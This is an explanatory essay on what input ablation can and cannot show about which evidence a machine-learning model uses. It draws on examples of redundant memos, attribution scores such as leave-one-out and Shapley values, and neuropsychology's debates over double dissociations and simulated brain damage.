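# What input ablation can and cannot prove about which evidence a model relies on

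## What removing part of an input tests

Input ablation is a way to find out what a machine-learning model depends on. An experimenter runs the model on an input, removes part of it, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. The part might be a patch of an image, a column in a patient's record, a paragraph in a document, or one step of the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Either result can mislead people about whether the model used the missing part. Most will infer that it did if the output changes and that it didn't if the output stays the same. The second inference is especially error-prone, because the rest of the input, or the model's memory of its training data, may be enough to produce the same answer.

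The reasoning behind ablation is much older than machine learning. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, and traces their logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. Neurologists reason in much the same way when a patient loses an ability after a stroke, and they have studied the limits of this reasoning for longer than machine learning researchers have.

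### The measurement

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put the measurement in one line. With M for the model, x for the full input and s for the part to remove:

**effect of s = d( M(x), M(x without s) )**

Here d measures the distance between two outputs. It can be crude (1 if the answer changes, 0 if it does not) or fine-grained, such as the fall in the probability the model gives its original answer. In their experiment, x was a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, and s was the hint, whose letter the researchers had picked at random. If the model's answer changes when the hint is removed, the hint made a difference on that question. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the hint, or the hint may have pointed to the option it would have chosen anyway.

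Testing a model "without s" requires choosing what, if anything, takes the place of s. *Deletion* removes s and closes the gap. *Masking* leaves a visible gap, such as a grey box over a chart or a placeholder word in a text. *Corruption* overwrites s with noise, blur or errors, and some of the original information may remain. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, since the output can still depend on what lies under the blur. *Substitution* replaces s with a version that supports a different answer, such as a memo with another figure in it. Unlike the other methods, substitution also adds evidence, which is its advantage.

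The way part of an input is removed can change the result. A black square in a photograph or a gap in the middle of a sentence may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, the output partly reflects the model's response to the square or gap itself.

Component ablation is a different experiment from input ablation because it disables part of the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes it as simulating a run of the model with one component disabled and measuring the effect on a task. The component might be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) or a direction in the model's internal activations. For instance, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set some or all of the weights in single components of five small language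 models to zero. They then scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. Activation patching, a related method, replaces a component's value with the value it had on some other input. Li and colleagues write its formula with the same d and the same M(x), so the formulas for the two kinds of experiment look nearly identical.

Input ablation changes the input and leaves the model intact, whereas component ablation damages part of the model and keeps the input the same. An input-ablation study therefore records the model's output for each input but does not observe anything inside the model.

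### Four claims

Suppose someone asks a model for a company's net income, deletes a table from the annual report, and wants to know what they can conclude from whether the answer changes. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that people conflate when they mask regions of a document. A claim about mechanism goes further than an answer to any of them.

**Item necessity** is the claim that the model's answer changes when one item is removed and the rest of the input stays the same. This claim restates the measurement, so it requires almost no inference. Removing the item once shows whether it is true, but only for that input and that method of removal.

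**Fact dependence** is the claim that the answer changes when every statement of the fact is removed. Testing it requires joint ablation, the removal of several items at once, and finding every statement is hard. If the experimenter misses a footnote with the same figure, the model can still give the same answer, and the result will look like an answer from memory. Yuan and colleagues found a copy of a needed fact outside the officially marked evidence for about one in five questions on long documents. Joint ablation also removes more text, so the experimenter needs to check that removing the same amount of unrelated text does not harm the answer as much.

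**Source of the answer** is the claim that the model took its answer from a particular item in the input, or from memory. People who ask whether a citation is honest usually want to know this. Yuan and colleagues write that when regions A and B both state the fact, "masking A, B or both cannot reveal which one the model used."

A **mechanistic conclusion** is a claim about the internal process that produced the answer. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, require a mechanistic explanation to identify the parts of the mechanism, the causal interactions between them and the organisation that gives rise to the behaviour. This standard is demanding even for researchers who can examine the model's internals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where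 a model declines a harmful request. If editing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not yet that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Deleting paragraphs from the input provides even less evidence about the mechanism.

The claims get harder to establish in this order, but establishing a harder one does not always establish the easier ones. An item can be necessary without being the source. For example, a covering note might read "use the figure in the May memo". Deleting the note may stop the model from giving the right number, even though the note never contained a number. An item can also be the source without being necessary, as the next example shows.

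### Two memos and two models

A model receives two memos, A and B, and a question about the budget. Both memos give the budget as 40. Model P reads memo A and turns to memo B only if A is missing. Model Q reads memo B and turns to A only if B is missing. Neither has any memory of the budget, so with no memo at all each replies "not stated". There are four ways to remove things from this input, counting the removal of nothing:

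| Memos in the input | P takes its answer from | P answers | Q takes its answer from | Q answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 40 | B | 40 |
| B only | B | 40 | B | 40 |
| A only | A | 40 | A | 40 |
| neither | – | not stated | – | not stated |

The two answer columns match in every row, and the rows cover every possible deletion. An experimenter who sees only answers therefore cannot tell P from Q, even by repeating the deletions. The two models differ internally only in the top row, the intact input, which is the case the experimenter set out to explain.

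The deletions show that neither memo is necessary for the answer, but that the answer does depend on the fact, since it disappears when both memos are removed. Both findings are true of both models. They are compatible, although reporting that "removing the memo made no difference" can sound as if the model did not use the documents. The answer comes from memo A for P and memo B for Q, but no row of answers shows this.

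Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this structure with a standard case from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the bottle breaks. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds that neither mattered. The case is called overdetermination if both rocks hit together, and preemption if Suzy's breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. P and Q are both cases of preemption, with the memos in opposite roles. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) makes the same point about small diagrams of artificial neurons. Two equivalent functions can have different causes for the same result, and when a neuron acts as a backup, switching off the real cause leaves the result unchanged. The paper proposes overriding a neuron's immediate predecessors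 and working backwards step by step, which requires access to the wiring that deleting memos does not provide.

P and Q form what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will not distinguish them, but a magnet will. Further deletions likewise cannot distinguish P from Q.

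Substitution can distinguish P from Q. If we leave memo A at 40 and change memo B to 50, P answers 40 and Q answers 50. A careful experimenter would then swap the figures. P should now answer 50 and Q 40, whereas a model that prefers the lower number, or remembers 40 from somewhere else, would answer 40 both times.

This is a real gain, but substitution only shows which memo the model follows when the memos disagree. To apply that result to the original input, where they agree, the experimenter has to assume that the model handles both situations in the same way. That is plausible for many systems, but it is an assumption about the inside of the model that the test does not check. Consider a model R that first compares the memos, then copies the figure from B if they agree and from A if they conflict. R gives the same answers as P in all four rows of the table and in both substitution tests,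 yet on the original input it takes its answer from B.

### Putting numbers on the memos

Most published work reports scores, which can make the problem harder to see. Let u be the value of an input, which is 1 if the model answers 40 and 0 otherwise. From the table, u(neither) = 0, u(A) = 1, u(B) = 1 and u(A and B) = 1.

The *leave-one-out score* of an item is the value of the full input minus the value of the input without that item. For memo A this is u(A and B) − u(B) = 1 − 1 = 0. For memo B it is also 0. Leave-one-out needs only one run on the full input and one more for each item, as *Jevidence* (2026) notes in using it to rank the parts of a document. But it can miss evidence that is repeated. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter a great deal together, and *Semantic Cooperative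 Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that scores also fall to zero for teams of AI agents whose contributions fully overlap. Methods trained on leave-one-out scores can inherit the problem. *Jevidence* uses the scores as training targets for a faster scoring method, and a method that learned such targets perfectly would give both memos 0.

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Add the items one at a time, note how much each raises the value on arrival, and average over every possible order. With two memos there are two orders. If A comes first it raises the value from 0 to 1, and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 1 and A adds nothing. So:

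**Shapley value of A = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½**

Memo B gets ½ by the same sum. This result follows from two of the rules that define the Shapley value. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the difference between the full input and the empty one, which is 1, and *symmetry* requires items that contribute equally in every combination to receive equal shares.

One half, unlike zero, reflects that the memos matter. It does not mean that the model drew half its answer from each memo, which neither P nor Q did. It is a share of credit that depends on the number of copies. With five identical memos, each would get one fifth, whichever one the model read. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves a related result for collections of models: a model that others could replace without loss can still have a positive Shapley value, because the value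 is designed to share rewards fairly, not to detect redundancy. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) shows the dilution in practice. It added duplicate features to a malware data set and applied SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. For one detector, roughly half of the original credit moved to the duplicates, with no effect on the predictions.

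Another score measures the effect of adding a single item to an empty input, and here it gives each memo 1. Memo A therefore scores 0, ½ or 1 depending on the formula, and all three scores are correct. A score of 0 means that removing A alone changes nothing, 1 means that A is enough by itself, and ½ is A's fair share. All three are computed from the same four values of u. Because P and Q share those values, no formula that uses only u can distinguish P from Q.

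Using one of these scores to decide whether a response came from the context or from memory can easily mislead. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when each piece of context is removed, discards the negative values, and turns the rest into shares. The rule counts pieces with at least an even share as support from the context, and pieces with smaller shares as mainly covered by what the model already knew. If no piece has a positive score, it assigns every piece to the model's prior knowledge. For the two memos, both scores are exactly 0, so the verdict is "memory" for both P and Q, although neither has any memory of the budget. If the scores were equal and slightly above zero, each memo would have an even share and the verdict would change to "context".

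Exact zeros may be an artefact of the toy example, since real models give probabilities that usually move a little when evidence is removed. Mueller concedes a similar point about model components. He notes that several causes of the same effect in a neural network often add up, so that each has a measurable effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had shown strict simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The same may well hold for inputs. A model that blends both memos would lose some confidence if either one were removed, and there may be no good answer to the question of which single memo it relied on.

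*Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well the small movements reveal a claim's source in six models. It used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751, perhaps because it takes out all the copies together. ContextCite, a more elaborate method that fits a simple model to 64 random ablations per claim, scored 0.507 on the one model reported for it, against 0.541 for plain leave-one-out on the same claims. The movements carry some information about source, but far too little to establish where any single claim came from.

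### What brain damage has to do with it

For well over a century, researchers have treated brain lesions as the best evidence of which regions a task needs, according to *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026). This is because a scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task would fail without it. The paper proposes applying the same standard of evidence to language models.

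Neuropsychologists never fully agreed on what a lesion proves. A patient who still reads after losing a region may never have used it for reading, or may now be using another route, as P uses memo B. Millière and Buckner point out that where many parts share the work, disabling a few can disturb interactions across the whole network, which makes the effect of local damage hard to interpret. Damage that impairs one ability and spares another is not always conclusive either. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which applies this reasoning to AI, counts a double dissociation (two kinds of damage with opposite patterns of loss) as stronger evidence. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their damaged models as stress tests, and decline to infer what a component normally does from what goes wrong without it.

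The comparison is limited because a stroke destroys tissue, so the clinician has to infer how the brain worked before the stroke from how it works now. This inference requires what neuropsychologists call the locality assumption, that the undamaged parts go on working as they did before the damage. Input ablation changes only what the model is given, and restoring the removed paragraph restores the original input. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so the experimenter doesn't have to consider whether the model has reorganised itself.

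Researchers who remove part of an input still have to ask whether the model does the same thing with the shorter input as it did with the full one. P does not, even though it is undamaged. A wrong answer after a deletion also cannot show which part of the model is responsible for an ability, since no part was disabled. The closest clinical comparison is covering one eye of a healthy person. If they can read the chart with either eye covered, neither eye is necessary, but the doctor still does not know how much each eye contributed when both were open.

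## Reading disorders and the logic of double dissociation

A stroke patient who fails a test may have lost something that particular test requires, or may now fail any test that is hard enough. Neuropsychologists try to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the patient's performance on different tasks. A *single dissociation* is when a patient does much better on one task than on another.

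Single dissociations are weak evidence of separate systems because tasks differ in difficulty. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a damaged knee that allows walking but not running. Walking still depends on the knee, but demands less of it. Similarly, the psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while rats that had lost as much as 50 per cent could still run a simpler one. This difference gives little reason to think that rats have a separate brain system for complex mazes.

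Hans-Lukas Teuber took up the problem in 1955, while discussing why damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. Davies's *Double Dissociation* sets out his reasoning. If the damage leaves discrimination by touch intact, the temporal lobes might be specialised for vision, but they might also serve both senses, with vision the more fragile of the two. Teuber proposed looking for damage elsewhere that impairs touch and spares vision. A simple difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, since vision would have to be the harder task for one patient and the easier for the other. Teuber called this combination a *double dissociation* and thought that "conclusive proof" of specialisation required it.

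Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the requirement that the two lesions be in different places, because they were more interested in identifying components of the mind than brain regions. This approach had an early success in memory research, where the dominant model in the 1960s held that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Patient KF, however, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he committed new material to long-term memory normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he said the case was theoretically impossible. KF's case persuaded researchers to take seriously the possibility that information can enter long-term memory without passing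 through the short-term store.

### How one system can produce opposite patients

Shallice later showed that difficulty can still cause trouble when there are two patients. Imagine a single system that serves two tasks. Performance on task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. Two patients with different amounts of damage might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

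| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 10% | 35% |

Patients A and B differ only in how much of the same system they have lost. Their scores still look like a double dissociation, because A does better on task I than on task II and B does the reverse. Shallice called such patterns *resource artefacts*. The clue to the artefact here is that B does worse than A on both tasks.

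Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients within each task as well. Patient A must do better than patient B on task I and worse on task II. If both tasks depend on a single resource, and losing more of it never improves performance, the patient with more of it left must do at least as well as the other on both tasks. This crossover therefore rules out a single shared resource, but it does not rule out a system with two parts that both tasks use.

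### Patients PW and CAV

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. People who have it make errors of meaning. One patient, GR, read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". They also tend to read concrete words, such as "rope", better than abstract words, such as "role". Bullinaria reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that patient PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract words. Patient CAV showed the opposite pattern, reading 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly.

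The scores cross over in the way Shallice requires. PW did better than CAV on concrete words (67% against 36%), and CAV did better than PW on abstract words (55% against 13%). A single resource shared by both kinds of word cannot explain this, so it is natural to infer that the brain has one module for the meanings of concrete words and another for the meanings of abstract words. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice called the idea that these meanings are anatomically separate "rather extreme", but acknowledged that the two patterns were hard to explain without it. They then offered an alternative explanation, using a neural network that they could damage.

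### Plaut's simulation

The network reads a word by turning its spelling into a meaning and its meaning into a pronunciation. Thirty-two units represent letters in particular positions. These feed ten intermediate units, which feed 98 units that each stand for a feature of meaning. Another ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units. This loop lets the network refine an approximate meaning into the exact one over several cycles. A similar arrangement, with 61 units for speech sounds, then produces the pronunciation.

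Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, pairing each concrete word with an abstract one that looked similar (TART and TACT, ROPE and ROLE). They gave the concrete words more features of meaning than the abstract ones. Other theorists had proposed this difference, and the rest of the explanation depends on it. After training, the network pronounced all 40 words correctly.

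They then removed a random fraction of the connections in one pathway, tested the network on all the words, and repeated this 50 times for each pathway and each level of damage. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined the resulting double dissociation in detail. It came from damage at two sites. One was the set of connections from the letter units to the intermediate units, which belongs to the direct pathway from spelling to meaning. The other was the set of connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units. The network's average scores in the 1993 simulations resemble those of the two patients:

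| | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of its letter-to-intermediate connections | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of its meaning-to-clean-up connections | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The whole network takes part in reading both concrete and abstract words, so neither pathway is a module for one kind. But the pathways do different jobs, which matter to different degrees for the two kinds of word. Concrete words have many features, so the clean-up loop can often repair a poor first approximation. Abstract words have few features, so they engage the loop less and rely more on the direct pathway. Damage to the direct pathway therefore harms the reading of abstract words more. Moderate damage to the loop harms both kinds about equally. When damage to the loop is severe, the network can no longer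 read most concrete words, but it can still read many abstract ones through the direct pathway alone.

Plaut and Shallice also checked this explanation against the undamaged network, with mixed results. Concrete words drove most clean-up units to values near 0 or 1, while abstract words left them near 0.5, as expected if the loop contributes less to reading abstract words. But abstract words were less well organised by meaning before the loop had any influence, the reverse of what Plaut and Shallice had suspected. CAV's errors provided some further support. Under the model, a patient who confuses words that look alike should tend to answer with the kind of word the patient reads better, and CAV's visual errors were more abstract than the words on the page.

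The damage may therefore have mostly affected one shared process in CAV and another in PW. The simulation shows that inferring two modules, one for each kind of word, from two patients with opposite impairments can be wrong even when their scores cross over. It does not show that human brains work this way, especially as it has only 40 words and a hand-made set of meanings.

### Equal amounts of random damage

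Plaut's paper also raises a problem for studies of single patients. Two lesions can remove the same fraction of connections from the same pathway and still have different effects, because they remove different connections. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the letter pathway in Plaut's simulation mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impaired concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. A researcher who saw one unusual lesion producing each deficit might infer two modules even though both lesions were in the same pathway.

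Malharin and colleagues tested whether this would happen in a simpler network with no intermediate layer, in which letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, which gave them 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one type or the other. Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections reproduced the mixture of deficits. It usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients were worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more, so it did not reproduce the mixture.

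But their standard for a double dissociation was low. They measured how far the network's output was from the correct meaning, and counted a simulated patient as impaired on one kind of word if the average distance was larger for that kind. With 100 random lesions, a few small differences in the unusual direction are not very surprising. They also don't amount to a pair like PW and CAV, whose scores on the two kinds of word differed by 54 and 19 percentage points. The training set was also uneven, with 60 concrete words and only 20 abstract ones.

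Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow used a stricter standard and far more lesions in a 2006 study that Davies describes. They trained one network to form plurals of nouns and past tenses of verbs, and made 13,720 damaged copies of it, each missing a different random 1% of its connections. They called performance intact if it was at least 95% of the original level and impaired if it was 50% or less. By this standard, 126 copies were intact on regular past tenses but impaired on irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse.

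One copy is enough to refute the claim that a double dissociation logically requires two mechanisms, but such a copy is very rare. The chance that two copies picked at random would form the double dissociation is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. Juola and Plunkett had argued a few years earlier, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, that such cases are just the tails of a bell curve of performance. The tails matter more in clinical research than we would expect from that probability, because neuropsychologists don't pick their patients at random. As Bullinaria points out, the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known.

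### What happens as networks grow

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater found in 1995 that small networks could produce convincing double dissociations, but that these turned into single dissociations as the networks grew. This seems to contradict Plaut's conclusion.

Their explanation starts with how a network learns. Each training example changes the connection weights slightly, and these changes add up. Bullinaria illustrates this with a network that learns to pronounce written words. Further training on "dint" improves its pronunciation of "tint", because both words need similar changes, while training on "pint" makes it worse. Training on one regular word improves others that follow the same pattern, so the network learns regular words sooner and ends up with a larger margin of safety on them. When damage weakens the signals, regular words are usually the last to fail. Bullinaria and Chater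 tried removing units, removing connections, shrinking all the weights and adding random noise to them. The results were very similar each time, with performance on irregular items declining first.

In a small network, chance can overwhelm this tendency. Bullinaria measures the risk with a ratio:

**C = signal from one connection / sum of all signals reaching the output unit**

Suppose an output unit receives signals of +5, −4 and +1, which add up to +2. For the first connection, C is 5/2 = 2.5. If we remove it, the sum becomes −3 and the output flips. The connection acts almost as a separate module, so which words fail depends on which connections happen to be removed. If the same total of +2 came from hundreds of small signals, removing any one of them would hardly matter. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units (the units between input and output) on the same simple task.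 Many signals were larger than the total in the network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in the one with 100. He concludes that avoiding these accidents can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units the task requires.

Bullinaria replies that his results agree with Plaut's and that the two differ only in vocabulary. Plaut damaged two places that contribute differently to reading the two kinds of word, so we should expect opposite deficits. Whether these places count as modules depends on the definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor describes a module as innate, hard-wired and sealed off from other information, while the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of those properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word.

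This is a good answer to the average results from the two sites, but it deals less directly with the claim that random damage at one site could produce either deficit. The argument about size suggests that the odd cases might disappear in a larger version of Plaut's network, since its intermediate and clean-up layers had only ten units each. Malharin and colleagues did not vary the size of their network, so their results don't show whether this is right.

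Bullinaria later found an exception to the rule that large, fully distributed networks produce only single dissociations. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, and showed it the irregular ones more often. Frequent training protects items from damage, as regularity does, so each set of items had one form of protection. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. By combining different amounts of damage with two methods, removing units and removing connections, he obtained a true crossover. This required a careful balance between frequency and regularity. It also depended on the two kinds of damage working at different rates, whereas researchers have often assumed that the various ways of damaging a network are equivalent, as Guest, Caso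 and Cooper (2020) note in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*.

The balance may be less artificial than it sounds. Irregular words tend to become regular or disappear unless people use them often, so the irregular words in real vocabularies are also the frequent ones.

### What a double dissociation does support

Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that there is no general rule for inferring separate systems from a double dissociation. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet people digest both foods with the same system, apart from some small chemical differences. Two tasks could likewise share everything except one tiny component each, and damaging those components separately would produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation.

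Another of Chater's examples involves no specialised component. People normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If the right hand is injured, the person can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left. If the legs are injured, the person can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. The result is a perfect double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same limbs and differ only in how a person can compensate for an injury.

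Chater accepts evidence from patients, but he wants researchers to judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence. A single dissociation can be powerful if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it, and the one in KF's memory is arguably an example.

Davies agrees that the rule is invalid but denies that neuropsychologists ever relied on it. In his view they infer the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do. They also assume that brain damage can remove components of the mind but cannot add new ones, so the undamaged components keep working as before. Martha Farah criticised a similar idea as the locality assumption. Another assumption is that all healthy people have the same basic set of components, because otherwise it would make little sense to combine two patients in one argument.

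Davies expresses the inference with Bayes' theorem. Let T1 be the theory that one mechanism serves both tasks, T2 the theory that there are two, and DD the double dissociation:

**new odds on T2 against T1 = old odds × Pr(DD | T2) / Pr(DD | T1)**

The old odds express how plausible the two theories were beforehand. Pr(DD | T2) is the probability of seeing the double dissociation if T2 is true, and Pr(DD | T1) is the same for T1. Dividing the first by the second shows how strongly the new evidence favours T2. Suppose that other evidence made T1 twenty times as likely as T2, and that the double dissociation is ten times as likely if T2 is true as if T1 is. The odds against T2 then fall from 20:1 to 2:1, so T1 is still more likely even though the new evidence for T2 is strong.

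Plunkett and Bandelow's figure of 1.3 in a million is a rough value for Pr(DD | T1) in their network, but it means little by itself. As Davies notes, one would also have to randomly damage a network with two separate routes and see how often the same pattern appears. If the pattern were just as rare there, the double dissociation would not favour either theory.

Simulations like these have given neuropsychologists more explanations to choose from. Patient KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular ones, while patient WB read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. One theory is that readers have one route that looks up known words and another that applies spelling rules, and that each patient has lost one of them. A rival theory is that one route goes through meaning and the other goes directly from spelling to sound, and that the direct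 route helps with irregular words as well as invented ones. Both theories can explain the two patients, so researchers have to choose between them using other evidence, such as whether patients who have lost some understanding of words also have trouble reading irregular ones.

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner asked what one can infer with fewer assumptions. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988), they showed that a single process can produce a double dissociation, and proposed looking for a stronger pattern, which they called *reversed association*. They returned to the subject in a 2003 editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij's reply to that editorial, explains the logic of reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise or fall together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between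 others.

Suppose a group scores 60% on task I and 50% on task II in condition A, and 70% and 35% in condition B. A single process could explain this if strengthening it helps task I and harms task II. Now add condition C, in which the group scores 40% and 30%. Both scores rise from C to A. If strengthening the process always improves or always worsens a given task's score, then a single process must either always move the two scores in the same direction or always move them in opposite directions. Here they move in the same direction from C to A and in opposite directions from A to B, so there must be at least two processes.

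PW and CAV produce this pattern once we add healthy readers, who read both kinds of word well. PW reads both kinds worse than healthy readers do, but reads one kind better than CAV and the other kind worse. If we assume that all of them started with the same reading system, at least two processes are involved. The same reasoning gives the right answer for the average scores of Plaut's network, because its direct pathway and clean-up loop are two processes. It would be wrong, however, to make the stronger inference that the network has one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

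Even the modest conclusion does not establish that the processes are independent of each other. Dunn and Kirsner believed that a reversed association showed this too, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample, in which one process gets weaker as the other gets stronger. If the first has strength p and the second contributes −p², then a task that needs both has the score p − p². This score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls, while the score on a task that depends only on p keeps rising. The two scores therefore rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, although each process completely determines the other.

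### Ablating circuits in language models

Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a set of components in a language model that carries out a particular task. To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they can ablate it and see whether the model can still do other tasks. By itself, this test produces only a single dissociation. If ablating a circuit for arithmetic ruins arithmetic and spares grammar, the circuit may be specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may just be the first ability to fail in a damaged model.

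The test would be much stronger with a second circuit whose ablation harms grammar more than arithmetic, particularly if the scores cross over as Shallice requires. It would also help to ablate many random sets of components of the same size, as Plunkett and Bandelow did with connections, to learn how often chance alone produces the pattern. Anyone with a copy of the model can do this, although clinicians cannot do it with patients. Some selectivity is built into circuits, because researchers usually choose components whose ablation harms the task. A fair test therefore needs examples that were not used to choose them.

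Even a clean crossover does not show what each circuit does. In Plaut's network, the clean-up loop refines the meanings of all words. A researcher who labelled it "the concrete-word circuit" would correctly predict the effect of severe damage but misdescribe the loop's function. Roll and colleagues similarly treat their artificial aphasias as stress tests, not as a guide to each component's normal function.

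### Removing evidence instead of damaging the system

The same reasoning applies when an experimenter leaves the model alone and removes parts of its input. Suppose a model answers two questions about each of many annual reports. Question A asks for net income and question B asks about a lawsuit. X is the income table and Y is a note on legal matters. The percentages of correct answers (invented again) are:

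| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 95% | 95% |
| X removed | 30% | 94% |
| Y removed | 93% | 25% |

Many answers to question A need the table, and many answers to question B need the note, given the rest of the report. The crossover also rules out the explanation that the deletions only disrupt the model in general, one more than the other, because the more disruptive deletion would then do at least as much harm to both questions. An experimenter who tested only one deletion on one question could not rule out that explanation.

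This pattern doesn't show that the model answers the two questions by separate processes. A model that used exactly the same components for both would show it too, because the income figure is in one part of the report and the lawsuit is in another. An accountant who read both parts the same way would produce the same table. A lesion study removes parts of the system under study, whereas X and Y are parts of the report.

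The model may still have used X to answer question B. Perhaps the income table has a footnote that describes the lawsuit, and the legal note explains which of several lawsuits the question refers to. If an appendix repeats the footnote, the model can use the appendix when X is removed, as model P used memo B. Accuracy on question B would then stay at 94% even if the model had taken every correct answer from X when X was present.

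## Compensation after damage, in brains and in networks

After a footnote is deleted from a report, a model can still answer correctly by using an appendix that repeats it. Similarly, a stroke patient may still be able to read, but by different means. Neuropsychologists who want to learn about healthy reading from such a patient have usually relied on the locality assumption, which holds that the undamaged parts of the mind still work as they did before the damage.

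In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) argued that the locality assumption, that damage to one component leaves the others working as before, is probably wrong in general. She traced it to the view that the mind consists of modules, each sealed off from information held in the others. She proposed instead that mental processing is graded, distributed and interactive, so a component may work differently once it loses signals it used to receive. She compared the two approaches on three disorders: a selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty moving visual attention away from a location, and an inability to recognise faces overtly. In each case, she argued, dropping the locality assumption led to a more plausible account of the healthy mind.

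### Knowledge of living things

Some patients can identify tools and furniture but not animals. Perhaps they have lost visual knowledge, since people know living things largely by how they look. But some of these patients have also lost non-visual knowledge of living things, such as what an animal does. Under the locality assumption, damage to visual knowledge could not cause this second loss, so the brain would seem to need a separate store for living things.

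Farah and a colleague had built a neural network to test another explanation. It had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meanings, of which 60 represented visual features and 20 represented functional ones, such as what a thing is for. The network learned to connect the names and pictures of ten living and ten non-living things. Volunteers had counted the visual and functional attributes in definitions of such things, and the two researchers used these counts to decide how many units of each kind should represent them. A living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units on average, and a non-living thing used 9.4 and 6.7. They reserved no part of the network for living things.

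They then destroyed meaning units at random and tested whether the network could still match names with pictures:

| Damage | Non-living things correct | Living things correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of visual units | 80% | 22% |
| 99% of visual units | 73% | 5% |
| 80% of functional units | 87% | 100% |
| 99% of functional units | 73% | 100% |

This is another double dissociation between categories in a network with no component for either one, as in Plaut's simulation of dyslexia. To test locality, the researchers then damaged only the visual units and scored how well the pattern on the intact functional units matched the correct one, with 1 as the score of the undamaged network. After 99% damage to the visual units, the score was 0.81 for non-living things and 0.65 for living things.

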